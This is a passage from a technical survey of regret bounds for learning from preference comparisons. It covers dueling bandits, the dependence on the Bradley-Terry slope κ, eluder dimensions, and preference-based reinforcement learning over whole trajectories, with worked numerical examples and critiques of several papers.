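- If no pair does, it discards every answer whose estimated reward is too far below the best estimate, and moves to layer ℓ + 1 with the rest. The permitted gap is 2^(-ℓ) times the layer's radius.
- If all remaining pairs have uncertainty below a final threshold, it shows the pair with the largest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty. It does not use the label to update any layer.

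The learner also weights each label by 2^(-ℓ) divided by the pair's uncertainty. Each weighted label in layer ℓ then multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by the same factor, 1 + 4^(-ℓ). Layer ℓ can therefore collect only about d × 4^ℓ labels, up to logarithmic factors, by the determinant argument for linear rewards. Each layer's radius adapts to the variance, so predictable labels give a smaller radius and earlier elimination.

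Writing v_t for the variance of the label in round t, the regret bound is of order

d √(v_1 + ... + v_T) + d,

up to logarithms. If all comparisons had certain outcomes, only the d would remain. If the variances are all constant, the bound is of order d√T, which matches a known lower bound. On synthetic data, Di and colleagues report lower regret than several algorithms that ignore the variance, and better adaptation when the variance differs between environments.

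The order notation treats the smallest slope as a constant. Ben Yahmed and colleagues restate the bound with the inverse of that slope, κ, included: dκ √(v_1 + ... + v_T) + dκ². Including κ removes the advantage under the Bradley-Terry model. Each v_t is the slope at some reward difference, so κ is at least 1/v_t, and κ²v_t is at least 1/v_t, which is at least 4. The first term is therefore at least 2d√T, however predictable the labels are.

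A successful dueling learner also doesn't receive predictable labels for long. As both of its answers approach the best one, their rewards become nearly equal, so each label's variance approaches 1/4 and the sum of the variances grows like T/4. The variances can stay low only if the learner keeps showing pairs in which one answer is much worse than the other, which increases its regret.

### When κ is a real cost

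*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that all earlier bounds of this kind for online RLHF grow exponentially with the reward range. One language model answer is often clearly better than another, which implies a wide range under the Bradley-Terry model. Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that the exponential factor might be unavoidable. The 2025 paper argues that the factor reflects a limitation of the existing algorithms, not just loose proofs, and presents SE-POPO as the first algorithm without it.

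The algorithm itself can cause the loss associated with a wide reward range. Suppose answers A, B and R have true rewards 5, 4 and -5, and the only other candidate reward function swaps the rewards of A and B. An optimistic learner compares its chosen answer with R in every round. A and B tie, because each has an advantage of 10 over R under one of the two candidates. Suppose the learner breaks the tie in favour of B. B beats R with probability 99.988% under the true reward and 99.995% under the other candidate, so the wrong candidate's average excess log-loss is only 0.000045 per label. With the radius log(2/0.05) = 3.69, the learner needs about 81,000 comparisons to exclude that candidate, and it loses 1 unit of reward in each of those rounds.

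Comparing A with B directly would take about eight labels, because A wins 73% of the time under the true reward and 27% of the time under the other candidate. The reward range is equally wide in both cases, but it increases the number of labels needed only when the comparison is with R.

### Localising the eluder dimension

Bakhtiari and colleagues study a related problem with feedback on single actions. Each action has an average cost between 0 and 1, and they seek a first-order bound, in which regret grows like the square root of the product of T and the best action's average cost. If that average cost is 0.01, this is a tenth of the usual √T. The improvement is possible because a label between 0 and 1 with a small mean also has a small variance. They cite a result by Foster and Krishnamurthy that log-loss can give such bounds but squared error cannot.

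In the logistic model, the average cost of action x is σ(f*(x)), so lower values of f* are better. If f* ranges from -S to S, the average cost can be as low as about e^(-S). Here κ is about e^S because σ is applied to a single value rather than to a difference between two. Their Theorem 2 shows that the usual eluder dimension, which they call global, can also grow exponentially with S. The regret bound multiplies the best cost by this dimension, so a large dimension can undo the gain from a small cost.

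The proof uses many actions whose feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, apart from one shared direction. Under the true weights, every action has f*(x) = -S/2, deep in the flat part of the sigmoid. Each action has a corresponding candidate that gives it the value 0, or a probability of 1/2, and gives the others roughly -S/2. The candidate's small errors on the other actions hardly change the predicted probabilities, so labels on those actions don't exclude it. The learner can therefore still be badly wrong about each new action, and the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

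The constants in this lower bound are very small. For the logistic model, Bakhtiari and colleagues state it as

(d - 1)/(4m) × exp(m/4300), where m is the smaller of ⌊S⌋ and d - 1.

With d = 10 and S = 5, it equals 0.45, which is no restriction. The exponential factor reaches 2 only when S is about 3,000. Their more general formula is better for large S, but its exponent still approaches only S/40. The theorem does not prove their claim that the global dimension can completely cancel the benefit of a small cost, because the cost can shrink like e^(-S) while the proven growth is at most about e^(S/40). It does prove that any upper bound on the global dimension must grow exponentially in S.

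Their remedy is the localised eluder dimension, which counts only errors of size at most s. It is the length of the longest eluder sequence at any precision between ε and s, with errors measured by expected excess loss. For the logistic model with s at most 1/(4κ), it is of order d log(1 + S²/ε), with no factor of κ.

The cap works because it keeps the relevant candidates in a region where the sigmoid's slope is nearly constant. If a candidate shows a new action to be a surprise at precision ω, we can move it towards the true weights until its expected excess on that action is exactly ω. By convexity, its excess on the earlier actions can only fall. Its error in f is then at most 2√(κω) on every action in the sequence, which is at most 1 under the cap. Within a distance of 1, the sigmoid's slope changes by at most a factor of e. The problem is then almost linear, with weighted data, so the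 determinant argument applies.

Larger surprises still add to the regret, but the proof counts them separately. The leading term of the resulting bound is of order d√T times the square root of the best cost, up to logarithms and factors of S, and e^S appears only in an additive term. An earlier method by Faury and colleagues reached a similar bound by running a warm-up phase until the confidence set was small. Bakhtiari and colleagues localise only in the analysis, so their learner needs no warm-up.

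### An objection and a correction

Ben Yahmed and colleagues object to the version of this work published in 2025. It localised by restricting the class to reward functions close to the truth on every action. The regret bound then needed an extra term for the rounds in which the learner acts on a function outside this class. The proof instead counted the rounds in which the function had a large error on the chosen action. That count grows only logarithmically, but the number of rounds in which the learner acts on a function outside the class can grow in proportion to T.

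For example, suppose an optimistic learner is maximising reward, action A has a true reward of 1 and action B has -3, and early feedback has shown only that B's reward is below 0. The learner keeps choosing A, and the reward function it acts on may give B a reward of -1 in every later round. That function is accurate about A but wrong by 2 about B, so it stays outside the restricted class.

The objection was right, and Bakhtiari and colleagues have since issued a corrected version. They thank Marc Abeille, a co-author of Ben Yahmed, for pointing out a serious error. The new definition puts the cap on the size of errors in an eluder sequence and no longer restricts the class. The proof now divides rounds according to the expected excess loss at the chosen action:

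- Rounds with an excess of at most s contribute to the leading term. They form a sequence in which every error is below the cap, so the localised dimension is enough to bound their sum.
- The number of rounds with an excess above s is at most (4β/s + 1) times the localised dimension at precision s, plus 1. The usual eluder lemma gives this count because it needs the dimension at only one precision.

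Neither part requires the function to be accurate about actions the learner doesn't choose. As far as I can tell, this answers the objection, and the additive term no longer contains a hidden count that could grow in proportion to T.

The additive term is still very large. For d = 10, S = 5 and δ = 0.05, the proof uses s = 1/(12e^5), about 1/1,800. With the paper's radius, the limit on the number of rounds above the cap exceeds the length of any run shorter than about 1.7 billion rounds, even if the localised dimension were only 1. The result establishes how regret eventually grows, but gives no useful numerical bound for a run of ordinary length.

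### A dimension that uses the slope

Ben Yahmed and colleagues change how the eluder dimension measures a surprise instead of capping it. In their locally sensitive eluder dimension, a new pair z is independent of earlier pairs z_1 to z_n if some candidate f satisfies

Σ D(p_i(f*), p_i(f)) ≤ ε² but σ'(f*(z)) (f*(z) - f(z))² > ε².

Here f(z) is the reward difference f assigns to the pair. The sum measures how well f predicts the earlier labels. The other condition weights the squared error on the new pair by the sigmoid's slope at the true reward difference, so an error where the sigmoid is flat gets little weight.

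This explains how the new dimension avoids the exponential lower bound. In that construction with S = 20, a candidate's expected excess loss on its own action is 0.69, while its slope-weighted squared error is 0.0045. This counts as a large surprise under the global dimension but a tiny one under the new dimension. For linear rewards, the new dimension is of order d log(1 + 1/ε), with an extra factor of about S but no factor of κ. It appears only in the analysis, so the learner never has to compute it.

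Their algorithm is called GINOP, for Generic Informative Optimism. With f̂_t as the maximum-likelihood candidate, it shows the pair x, x' that maximises

f̂_t(x) + f̂_t(x') + ω_t(x, x').

The rule favours two answers that both have high estimated rewards and whose reward difference is still uncertain. An answer paired with itself has width zero, so GINOP shows the same answer twice only when no other pair has enough uncertainty to make up for a lower estimated reward. Di and colleagues use a similar rule among the answers that survive elimination, but GINOP applies it to all answers from the start.

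Suppose f̂_t is the true reward in the example with A, B and R. The pair A and B scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, A with itself scores 10, and A with R scores 1. GINOP therefore compares A with B, which resolves the question in about eight labels.

### Why κ leaves the leading term

The proof has four steps. It assumes coverage and the limit on lucky fits.

**Bound each round by its width.** Let ρ_t be the average regret in round t, and x* the best answer. Coverage gives

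2ρ_t ≤ [f̂_t(x*) - f̂_t(x)] + ω_t(x*, x) + [f̂_t(x*) - f̂_t(x')] + ω_t(x*, x').

GINOP selected the pair (x, x') over (x*, x'), so f̂_t(x*) - f̂_t(x) is at most ω_t(x, x') - ω_t(x*, x'). It also selected (x, x') over (x, x*), which gives the matching inequality for x'. After substituting both inequalities, every width that involves x* cancels, and ρ_t ≤ ω_t(x, x').

**Add up the widths.** Write s_t for the slope at the true reward difference of the pair shown in round t, d_σ for the locally sensitive dimension and N for the covering number. The eluder argument gives two sums, up to logarithms:

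Σ √s_t ω_t is of order √(T d_σ log(N/δ)), and Σ ω_t² is of order κ d_σ² log(N/δ).

Only the sum without slope weights contains κ.

**Relate the slope to the regret.** The slope is 1/4 when two answers have equal reward. If the slope is much lower, their rewards are far apart, so at least one of the answers is bad and the round has high regret. The reward difference is at most 2ρ_t, and the slope changes by at most 1/4 per unit of reward, so

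1/4 ≤ s_t + ρ_t/2.

Take square roots, multiply by ω_t and sum. The regret R is then at most 2 Σ √s_t ω_t + √2 Σ √ρ_t ω_t.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most √(Σ ω_t²) √R. The regret R therefore satisfies an inequality of the form R ≤ a + b√R, which implies R ≤ 2a + b². The term a contains the slope-weighted widths, and b² contains κ.

The regret is therefore of order

√(T d_σ log(N/δ)) + κ d_σ² log(N/δ).

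For linear rewards, d_σ and log N are both of order d, so the bound becomes d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for linear dueling bandits, by Saha, by Bengs and colleagues, and by Li and colleagues, had κ in the leading term, which was κd√T.

The main theorem should be read with d_σ and the logarithm inside the square root, as they are in the general summation lemma and the last line of the proof. That reading gives the stated d√T for linear rewards, so the linear result holds. The theorem's statement can also be read with both terms outside the root, but that would give d²√T.

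The d_σ² factor in the lower-order κ term can be reduced to d_σ. By the eluder lemma, the slope-weighted squared error exceeds a given level y in at most (4β/y + 1) d_σ rounds. Bakhtiari and colleagues integrate such counts over all levels, and doing the same here gives a sum of order β d_σ log T. The linear bound then becomes d√T + κd², up to logarithms and factors of S.

### How much the better bound says in practice

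Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as scores. This is true of the growth rate for large T. When two answers have equal reward, a comparison is about as informative as a score of their reward difference whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, and this constant factor doesn't change the rate.

But the κ term can dominate for a very long time. With d = 10 and S = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, κd³ is 22 million. The leading term, 10√T, matches that only when T is about 5 trillion. If the κ term is improved to κd², the leading term matches it after about 50 billion rounds. The new bound becomes smaller than the older κd√T much earlier, after roughly d⁴ rounds (10,000 here), or about d² rounds (100) with the improved κ term.

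The experiments are much shorter. Each run had 30 possible answers and 2,000 rounds, and the reported regret is an average over 20 runs.

| Rewards | Algorithms compared with GINOP | Result for GINOP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 10, 15 or 20 features and S = 2 | MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB | lower regret than all three |
| The Ackley function, a standard test function with many local optima | POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF | lower regret than the first two, similar to MR-LPF |
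| A cosine of a linear function of 10 features | NDB-UCB, NDB-TS, both based on neural networks | lower regret than both |

MR-LPF is the only competitor whose regret bound also avoids κ in the leading term, which it achieves by working in phases. It performs like GINOP, which is consistent with the explanation that dependence on κ makes the other competitors perform worse. But the evidence is indirect, because the algorithms also differ in how they choose pairs and set their bonuses, and no experiment varies only the reward range.

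The linear experiments also use a modest reward range. With S = 2, κ can be at most 57. The answers are random corners of a cube, and with ten features the rewards of 30 answers typically span about 2.6, even if the true weights have their maximum length. κ is then about 15, far below the 22,000 that motivates the theory.

These runs also do not test the regret bound. When S = 2, a learner can lose at most 4 per round, or 8,000 in total, while κd³ alone is about 57,000. With ten features, the proven radius would be more than 30,000, too large to exclude any candidate from the set within 2,000 comparisons. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not report the radius they used, but it was presumably much smaller, in which case its coverage is unproven. The experiments support the selection rule and the use of slope weights more than they support the theorem.

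It remains unclear whether an additive κ term is necessary. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* makes the stronger claim that the number of labels need not grow exponentially with the reward range. That is plausible when the learner only has to find the best answer to each prompt. If labellers almost always prefer A to B, the learner can discard B without knowing whether the reward difference is 6 or 10. The exact difference would matter only if, within the reward class, it helped predict the rewards of other answers that might still be the best.

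## What changes when whole trajectories are compared?

In the problems so far, the learner's answer to one prompt had no effect on the next prompt. But when a robot takes a wrong turn, it affects every later step. If a labeller compares two runs of the robot, a single label covers a long chain of choices, and the learner may not know what other choices would have led to.

### Episodes with one label

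The standard model is an episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode has H steps (the horizon). At step h, the learner sees a state s_h and picks an action a_h, and the environment draws the next state from the dynamics P, a distribution that depends only on s_h and a_h. The sequence τ = (s_1, a_1, ..., s_H, a_H) is a trajectory. A reward function f now gives a number to a whole trajectory, and the value of a policy is the average true reward of the trajectories it produces.

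Feedback arrives once per episode. Either a rater scores the trajectory, or the learner runs two policies and a labeller picks the better trajectory. The Bradley-Terry model applies as before, with two trajectories in place of two answers, and T now counts episodes. Wang and colleagues require that the learner produced both trajectories, because people may be unable to judge artificial ones. The learner must therefore find a policy that reaches a rare state before it can get feedback on that state.

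When a language model writes a single answer, Kausik and colleagues describe each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so the dynamics are known and the whole answer can count as one action, as in the earlier sections. The dynamics become unknown when something else, such as a user or a software tool, responds between steps.

### Dividing credit among the steps

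Suppose an episode has two steps with a choice between L and R at each, and the trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for the two choices. Under candidate f1, choosing L at the first step is worth 1 more than choosing R, and the second choice makes no difference. Under f2, the first choice makes no difference, and choosing L at the second step is worth 1 more than choosing R. Both candidates predict that LL beats RR 73% of the time, so labels comparing those trajectories can't distinguish them. When LL is compared with RL, f1 predicts that LL wins 73% of the time and f2 predicts 50%. If f1 is true and the radius is log(2/0.05) = 3.69, f2 leaves the set after about 33 labels from this second comparison.

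The learner therefore doesn't need a label for each step if it can vary the steps separately. If each step's reward is linear in d features, the trajectory's reward is linear in the sum of those features over the steps, with the same d weights, so the confidence sets for linear rewards still apply. The summed feature vector can be H times as long as a single step's, which adds about d log H to Lee and colleagues' confidence radius.

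Additive rewards also help when the learner must judge a new policy from data that an old one collected. Let g be a candidate reward function's error in the total reward of a trajectory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bounds the candidate's error in the value gap between the two policies by √(H C Var(g)). The variance is over the collected trajectories, and C measures how well they cover the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. Suppose the new policy visits each pair at most twice as often as the old one at every step, so that C = 2. Over ten steps (H = 10), a trajectory can still be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely under the new policy as under the old. A bound derived by reweighting whole trajectories could therefore have a factor of 1,024 where this one has HC = 20.

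Without such structure, working out how much each step contributed can be impractical. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with H dials and A settings per dial that pays a reward only for the complete correct combination. They prove that if feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(A^H T). A lock with four dials of ten settings each is then as hard to learn as a choice among 10,000 unrelated actions. If the lock clicks after each correct dial, and the clicks are reliable, the learner can solve one dial at a time and try at most about 40 settings.

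A long horizon can also make labels less informative. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by H, and κ is about e^H, or 485 million for 20 steps. κ does not grow with H in this way if the total reward has a fixed range, so interpreting a bound's dependence on H requires knowing which convention it uses.

### A second set for the dynamics

When the dynamics are unknown, a policy's value depends on both P and f. The learner therefore keeps one set of dynamics that fit the observed transitions and another of rewards that fit the labels. Both sets must contain the truth simultaneously, so each gets part of the failure probability δ. Comparing two trajectories yields about 2H observed transitions but only one label.

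Suppose a good final state is worth 1 more than a bad one, and action L reaches the good state with a probability 0.2 higher than R does. L is then worth 0.2 more than R. An optimistic candidate might put the difference in probability at 0.4 and the difference in reward at 1.5, which gives L an advantage of 0.6. The error of 0.4 splits into two parts:

(0.4 - 0.2) × 1.5 + 0.2 × (1.5 - 1) = 0.3 + 0.1.

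The first part comes from the dynamics and the second from the rewards. In general, if V(P, f, π) is the value of policy π under dynamics P and reward f,

V(P, f, π) - V(P*, f*, π) = [V(P, f, π) - V(P*, f, π)] + [V(P*, f, π) - V(P*, f*, π)].

The set of dynamics controls the first bracket and the set of rewards controls the second. Both terms in the second bracket use the true dynamics, so this bracket is the average error of f on trajectories like those the learner observes when it runs π.

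Errors in the estimated dynamics add up over an episode. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show this in *Human-in-the-loop* with hybrid trajectories that follow the estimated dynamics for the first h steps and the true dynamics afterwards. Raising h by one changes the dynamics at only one step, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors at the episode's H steps. If the estimated chance of any set of next states is off by at most 0.01 at each step, then over 20 steps the estimated chance of any event is off by at most 0.2.

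### Playing the most uncertain pair of plausible policies

Chen and colleagues use these ideas in their PbOP algorithm, which works with general classes of dynamics and preferences. Each function in their preference class gives the probability that one trajectory beats another, and they don't assume a reward function. The best policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists if policies may be random, even when preferences are cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option with probability 1/3 never loses on average.

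This best policy can differ from the one with the highest average reward. Suppose policy X always earns 0, while policy Y earns 3 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Y wins 57% of comparisons against X, even though its average reward is -2.2.

In each episode, PbOP takes five steps.

1. Fit a preference function to the past labels by least squares, and keep every function whose predictions on the compared pairs are close enough to the fitted ones.
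2. Do the same for the dynamics, by checking how well each candidate predicts the average of some function V of the next state. Algorithms that observe rewards usually take V to be their estimate of future reward. The rewards here are hidden, so PbOP takes the V on which the remaining candidates disagree most.
3. Define the uncertainty of a pair of trajectories as the width of the preference set for that pair plus the widths of the dynamics set at every step of both.
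4. Keep each policy that would win at least half the time against every other policy under the fitted models, once the pair's uncertainty is added to its win probability.
5. Run the two remaining policies whose trajectories have the largest expected uncertainty.

If both sets contain the truth, the best policy π* survives step 4. Let π be either of the two policies played. Because π also survived, π* beats it under the fitted models with probability at most 1/2 plus the uncertainty of the pair π* and π. The fitted models may be wrong by up to that same uncertainty, so the true probability is at most 1/2 plus twice the uncertainty. Step 5 chooses the most uncertain pair of surviving policies, so the uncertainty of π* and π is at most that of the pair played.

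The eluder argument then bounds the sum over episodes. Measured in win probability above 1/2, the regret is of order

√(d_P H T log(N_P/δ)) + √(d_L T log(N_L/δ)),

up to logarithms, where d_P and N_P are the eluder dimension and covering number for the dynamics, and d_L and N_L are those for the preferences. H appears only in the first term because a win probability lies between 0 and 1 however long the trajectories are. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a learner that runs one trajectory per episode and receives a score of 0 or 1.

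One step of the proof wrongly assumes that trajectories simulated with the fitted dynamics have the same distribution as the observed ones. Capping each pair's uncertainty at 1 and using the hybrid argument once more fixes this, but worsens the bound by a constant factor.

For linear classes, the bound is within a factor of √H of the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. The lower bound comes from turning scores into comparisons. Given two trajectories with scores of 0 or 1, the one with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Any algorithm for comparisons can therefore solve the problem with scores, so the lower bound for scores applies to it too. Chen and colleagues conjecture that variance-based inequalities could remove the extra √H from the upper bound.

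For Bradley-Terry labels, their bound still depends on κ, which is hidden inside d_L. For linear rewards passed through a sigmoid, they give a dimension of d times the square of the ratio between the sigmoid's largest and smallest slopes. This ratio is κ/4, or about 5,500 when rewards can differ by 10, and the second term of the regret bound grows in proportion to this ratio.

The larger obstacle is computation, since steps 4 and 5 of the algorithm search over all policies that may depend on the whole history. With two states, two actions and a fixed starting state, a three-step episode has 21 possible histories at which to choose an action, so there are 2²¹ (about two million) deterministic policies. A four-step episode has 2⁸⁵, about 4 × 10²⁵. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

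### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues avoid designing a new algorithm. Their interface, P2R, supplies approximate rewards to any existing algorithm that learns from numerical rewards and tolerates small errors in them. It first stores one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ that has no stored estimate, there are two cases:

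- If all candidates in the confidence set agree about f(τ) - f(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, P2R returns the difference under any one of them and collects no labels.
- Otherwise, it collects m comparisons of τ with τ₀ and estimates the difference by inverting the sigmoid at the observed win rate. It returns this estimate and removes every candidate whose summed squared error on the estimates so far exceeds ε₀²/4.

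In the second case, candidates that agree closely on the earlier trajectories disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension d limits how often this can happen. For the true reward to remain among the candidates after about d such updates, each estimate must be accurate to about ε₀/(2√d), which requires a number of labels m of order dκ²/ε₀² per estimate, up to logarithmic factors. The total number of labels is of order d²κ²/ε₀² and doesn't grow with the number of episodes the algorithm runs.

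With d = 10, ε₀ = 0.1 and κ = 57, this is about 3 million labels per trajectory and 32 million in all, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires independent labels, but one person who judges the same two trajectories repeatedly would probably remember the earlier answer.

The algorithm's tolerance for errors determines ε₀. With finitely many states and actions, algorithms can typically tolerate reward errors of order ε/H and still find a policy within ε of the best, so the number of labels grows like H²/ε². The algorithm also handles the unknown dynamics, so P2R needs only a set of rewards. Like any method with a fixed reference, P2R is better suited to finding one good policy than to keeping users satisfied during learning.

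P2R returns f(τ) - f(τ₀) instead of f(τ), and functions of this form may lie outside the original class. Wang and colleagues therefore enlarge the class to all functions f + c, with c between -H and 0 when trajectory rewards lie between 0 and H. The constant c is the free shift described earlier. Adding it has little effect for linear rewards, but it raises the paper's bound on the eluder dimension of a general class from d to order H d^1.5/ε. With d = 50, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that expression is about 35,000, and the number of labels depends on the square of the dimension.

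### When the labeller's state changes

Someone reading a long answer may become confused or annoyed partway through, which affects how they judge the rest. Kausik and colleagues model such internal states, which the learner never observes. In their model, the labeller gives feedback at p of the H steps, and each reward depends on the current state, the current action, and an internal state that the history determines.

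When whole trajectories are compared, the best action can depend on the past even if the dynamics don't. In one example from the literature, the environment starts in state 1 and moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability at every step. A trajectory earns a reward of 1 if the learner picks action 2 until state 2 first appears and action 1 from then on. A policy with memory can always succeed. A policy that uses only the current state and the step number succeeds at most 75% of the time, because the right action in state 1 at the third step depends on whether state 2 has already appeared.

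Ordinary algorithms can handle a reward that depends on the whole history if they treat that history as the state, but with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps there are about 10¹⁷ histories. POR-UCRL, an algorithm from Kausik and colleagues, instead fits the dynamics to single transitions and lets only the reward depend on the history.

That algorithm learns from scores. The version for comparisons uses the rule described earlier, which plays the most uncertain pair among the policies that could be optimal. With unknown dynamics, a candidate is a pair (P, f). The earlier proof still bounds the loss of each played policy by the largest difference, over any two candidates, in the value gap between the two played policies. Comparing both candidates with the truth on both policies gives four errors. Each splits into a dynamics error and a reward error, as above, and the confidence sets already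 control the sums of both.

This turns the confidence sets of an optimistic algorithm for scores into an algorithm for comparisons. With the sets of POR-UCRL, the regret is of order

p × (number of states) × √(H × (number of actions) × T) + Σ √(d_h T log N_h),

up to logarithms, where the sum runs over the p feedback steps, and d_h and N_h are the eluder dimension and covering number of the rewards at step h. Kausik and colleagues use the dimension for scores here, but d_h should be the dimension of the reward differences, which can be far larger, as in the earlier example with 100 candidates. The rule also still requires a search over history-dependent policies.

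### Bounds from 2026

*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a regret bound that grows like √T for broad classes of functions. Its algorithm, RTPQ, uses comparisons to learn how much reward to expect after each action. The bound depends on a new quantity, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which accounts for the length of the trajectories and for the fact that labels are only comparisons.

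In a linear Markov decision process, where the rewards and the dynamics are linear in d known features, this dimension is of order dH. The regret is then of order

dH√T × max(H^(3/2), κ),

up to logarithms. (Mao and colleagues write 1/κ for what is κ here.) If the total rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than 2, κ is 9.5, and the horizon term is the larger one from five steps onwards. If the difference can be as large as H, κ is always larger and grows exponentially with the horizon.

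Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. Their bound supports this in how it grows with T, but the linear version also includes a factor of κ. With H = 1, it becomes dκ√T, which matches the older bounds for linear dueling bandits. Ben Yahmed and colleagues removed κ from the leading term in that case, but no result covered so far in this report does the same for trajectories.

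*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies rewards and dynamics that are smooth but not linear in a fixed number of features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and it corresponds to an infinite list of features of declining importance. Here, the importance of the j-th feature declines at least as fast as j^(-γ), with γ > 1 (β_p in the paper). For the Matérn family of kernels, γ = 1 + 2ν/d, where ν measures smoothness and d is now the number of dimensions needed to describe a state-action pair.

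The PROSTO algorithm estimates the rewards by minimising the log-loss plus a penalty, using the difference between the two trajectories' summed features as input. A standard exploration bonus would require knowing the trajectory in advance, so PROSTO instead adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the data are sparse. It never searches over policies, and its running time is polynomial in T.

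The main difficulty is the union bound. PROSTO estimates the value of the next state from the same data it uses to learn the dynamics, so its confidence bounds must hold for every value function it might compute. For linear classes, the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, where ε is the scale of the cover. For kernels, it can grow like (1/ε)^(4/(γ-1)). With γ = 1.5, halving ε multiplies this expression by 256.

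The resulting regret is of order

κ × max(H^2.5 × T^(1 - (γ-1)²/(2γ(γ+1))), H³ × T^(1 - (γ-1)/(2(γ+1)))),

up to logarithms. The first term dominates for large T. The table shows its growth for Matérn kernels with ν = 5/2.

| Dimensions of state and action | γ | Growth of regret | Episodes needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | T^0.80 | 33 times as many |
| 5 | 2 | T^0.92 | 4,096 times as many |
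| 10 | 1.5 | T^0.97 | about a billion times as many |

Pavlovic and colleagues say this is the first algorithm for comparisons whose average regret tends to zero for every Matérn kernel. In ten dimensions, that guarantee means little in practice. Because step rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ also grows like e^H. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether the rate can be improved. The partitioning methods that achieve the best rates in simpler kernel problems need to know in advance which region a trajectory will visit.

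Smoother functions give better rates. *UBP2* (2026) also uses kernel models for both rewards and dynamics, and its regret bound depends on how much information T observations can provide. For the RBF kernel, whose functions are infinitely smooth, that amount grows like (log T)^(d+1) in d dimensions, so the average regret tends to zero. But with ten dimensions, (log T)¹¹ exceeds T until T is about 5 × 10¹⁷.

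The next table compares the main methods. Regret for PbOP is in win probability, and for the others in reward.

| Method and setting | Feedback | Complexity measure | Dependence on H and T | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP: general dynamics and preferences | One comparison per episode, or one score of 0 or 1 in a variant | Eluder dimensions and covering numbers of both classes | Regret √(HT) + √T | No efficient method, because it searches all history-dependent policies |
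| P2R: any algorithm that tolerates small reward errors | Repeated comparisons with one fixed trajectory | Eluder dimension of the reward class enlarged by a constant | Labels grow like H²/ε² for finitely many states and actions, and not with T | If the underlying algorithm and the set's width can be |
| Dueling reduction with POR-UCRL sets: finitely many states and actions, hidden labeller states | Comparisons at p steps per episode | Eluder dimension and covering number of reward differences | Regret p√(HT) + p√T | Requires a search over history-dependent policies |
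| RTPQ: general classes, with the rate for linear processes | One comparison per episode | Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension | Regret H√T × max(H^(3/2), κ) | The proven efficiency is statistical |
| PROSTO: smooth rewards and dynamics | One comparison per episode | Decay rate γ of the kernel's features | Regret κH^2.5 × T^(1 - (γ-1)²/(2γ(γ+1))) for large T | Yes, in time polynomial in T |

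## Which feedback shrinks the set where it matters?

A confidence set can shrink a great deal without improving the learner's choice of policy. Suppose every reward function left in the set scores answer D below answer A, by anywhere from 3 to 9. More comparisons could narrow that range, but they would not improve the choice, because every good policy avoids D whatever the size of the gap. Comparisons help when they reduce uncertainty about answers that the best policy might give.

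### Pessimism with fixed data

The principle is easiest to derive for a learner that has a fixed set of labels and must choose one policy. Optimism is a bad rule here because it favours policies of uncertain value, and no later label will correct a mistake. The learner can be pessimistic instead. For each policy π, it computes the smallest value of f(π) - f(π₀) over the confidence set, then picks the policy π̂ whose smallest value is largest. If coverage holds,

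f*(π̂) - f*(π₀) ≥ min [f(π̂) - f(π₀)] ≥ min [f(π*) - f(π₀)] ≥ f*(π*) - f*(π₀) - ω(π*, π₀),

with both minima taken over the set. The first step holds because f* is in the set, the second because of how the learner chose π̂, and the third because no member differs from f* on a pair by more than the width. The suboptimality of π̂ is therefore at most ω(π*, π₀).

The bound here depends only on the width at the best policy, whereas the optimistic learner's bound was the width at the policy it chose. The data therefore don't have to be informative about bad policies. Papers on offline learning say the data must "cover" the best policy, which is a different sense of the word from the one in "coverage event".

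In the four-candidate example, suppose labels on A and B have removed f2 and f3, and B is the reference. A is 1 better than B under both remaining candidates. C is 1 worse than B under f1 and 2 better under f4, so the pessimistic learner picks A. If f1 is true, A is the best answer and the bound is zero. If f4 is true, C is the best answer and the learner loses 1, within the bound of 3. Picking C would have lost 2 under f1.

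### What one more score is worth

Zhang and colleagues use this argument to choose which transitions to have scored. Their learner has a large fixed set of recorded transitions without rewards and can request scores for a few of them. After each request, it fits the ridge estimate and computes a conservative reward for every state and action. This is the larger of zero and the estimate minus αu, where u = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), since true rewards are never negative in this setting. Rewards t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

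Write J for a policy's value under the true reward and J̃ for its value under the conservative one. The suboptimality splits into three parts:

J(π*) - J(π̂) = [J(π*) - J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) - J̃(π̂)] + [J̃(π̂) - J(π̂)].

If coverage holds, the last bracket is at most zero because the conservative reward never exceeds the true one. The middle bracket is the planning error that comes from having limited transition data, and a term Γ bounds it. In the first bracket, the two rewards differ by at most 2αu at each step. This gives

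suboptimality ≤ Γ + (2α/(1 - γ)) √(E[u²]),

where the average E is over the states and actions that the best policy visits. Buying scores can reduce only the second term.

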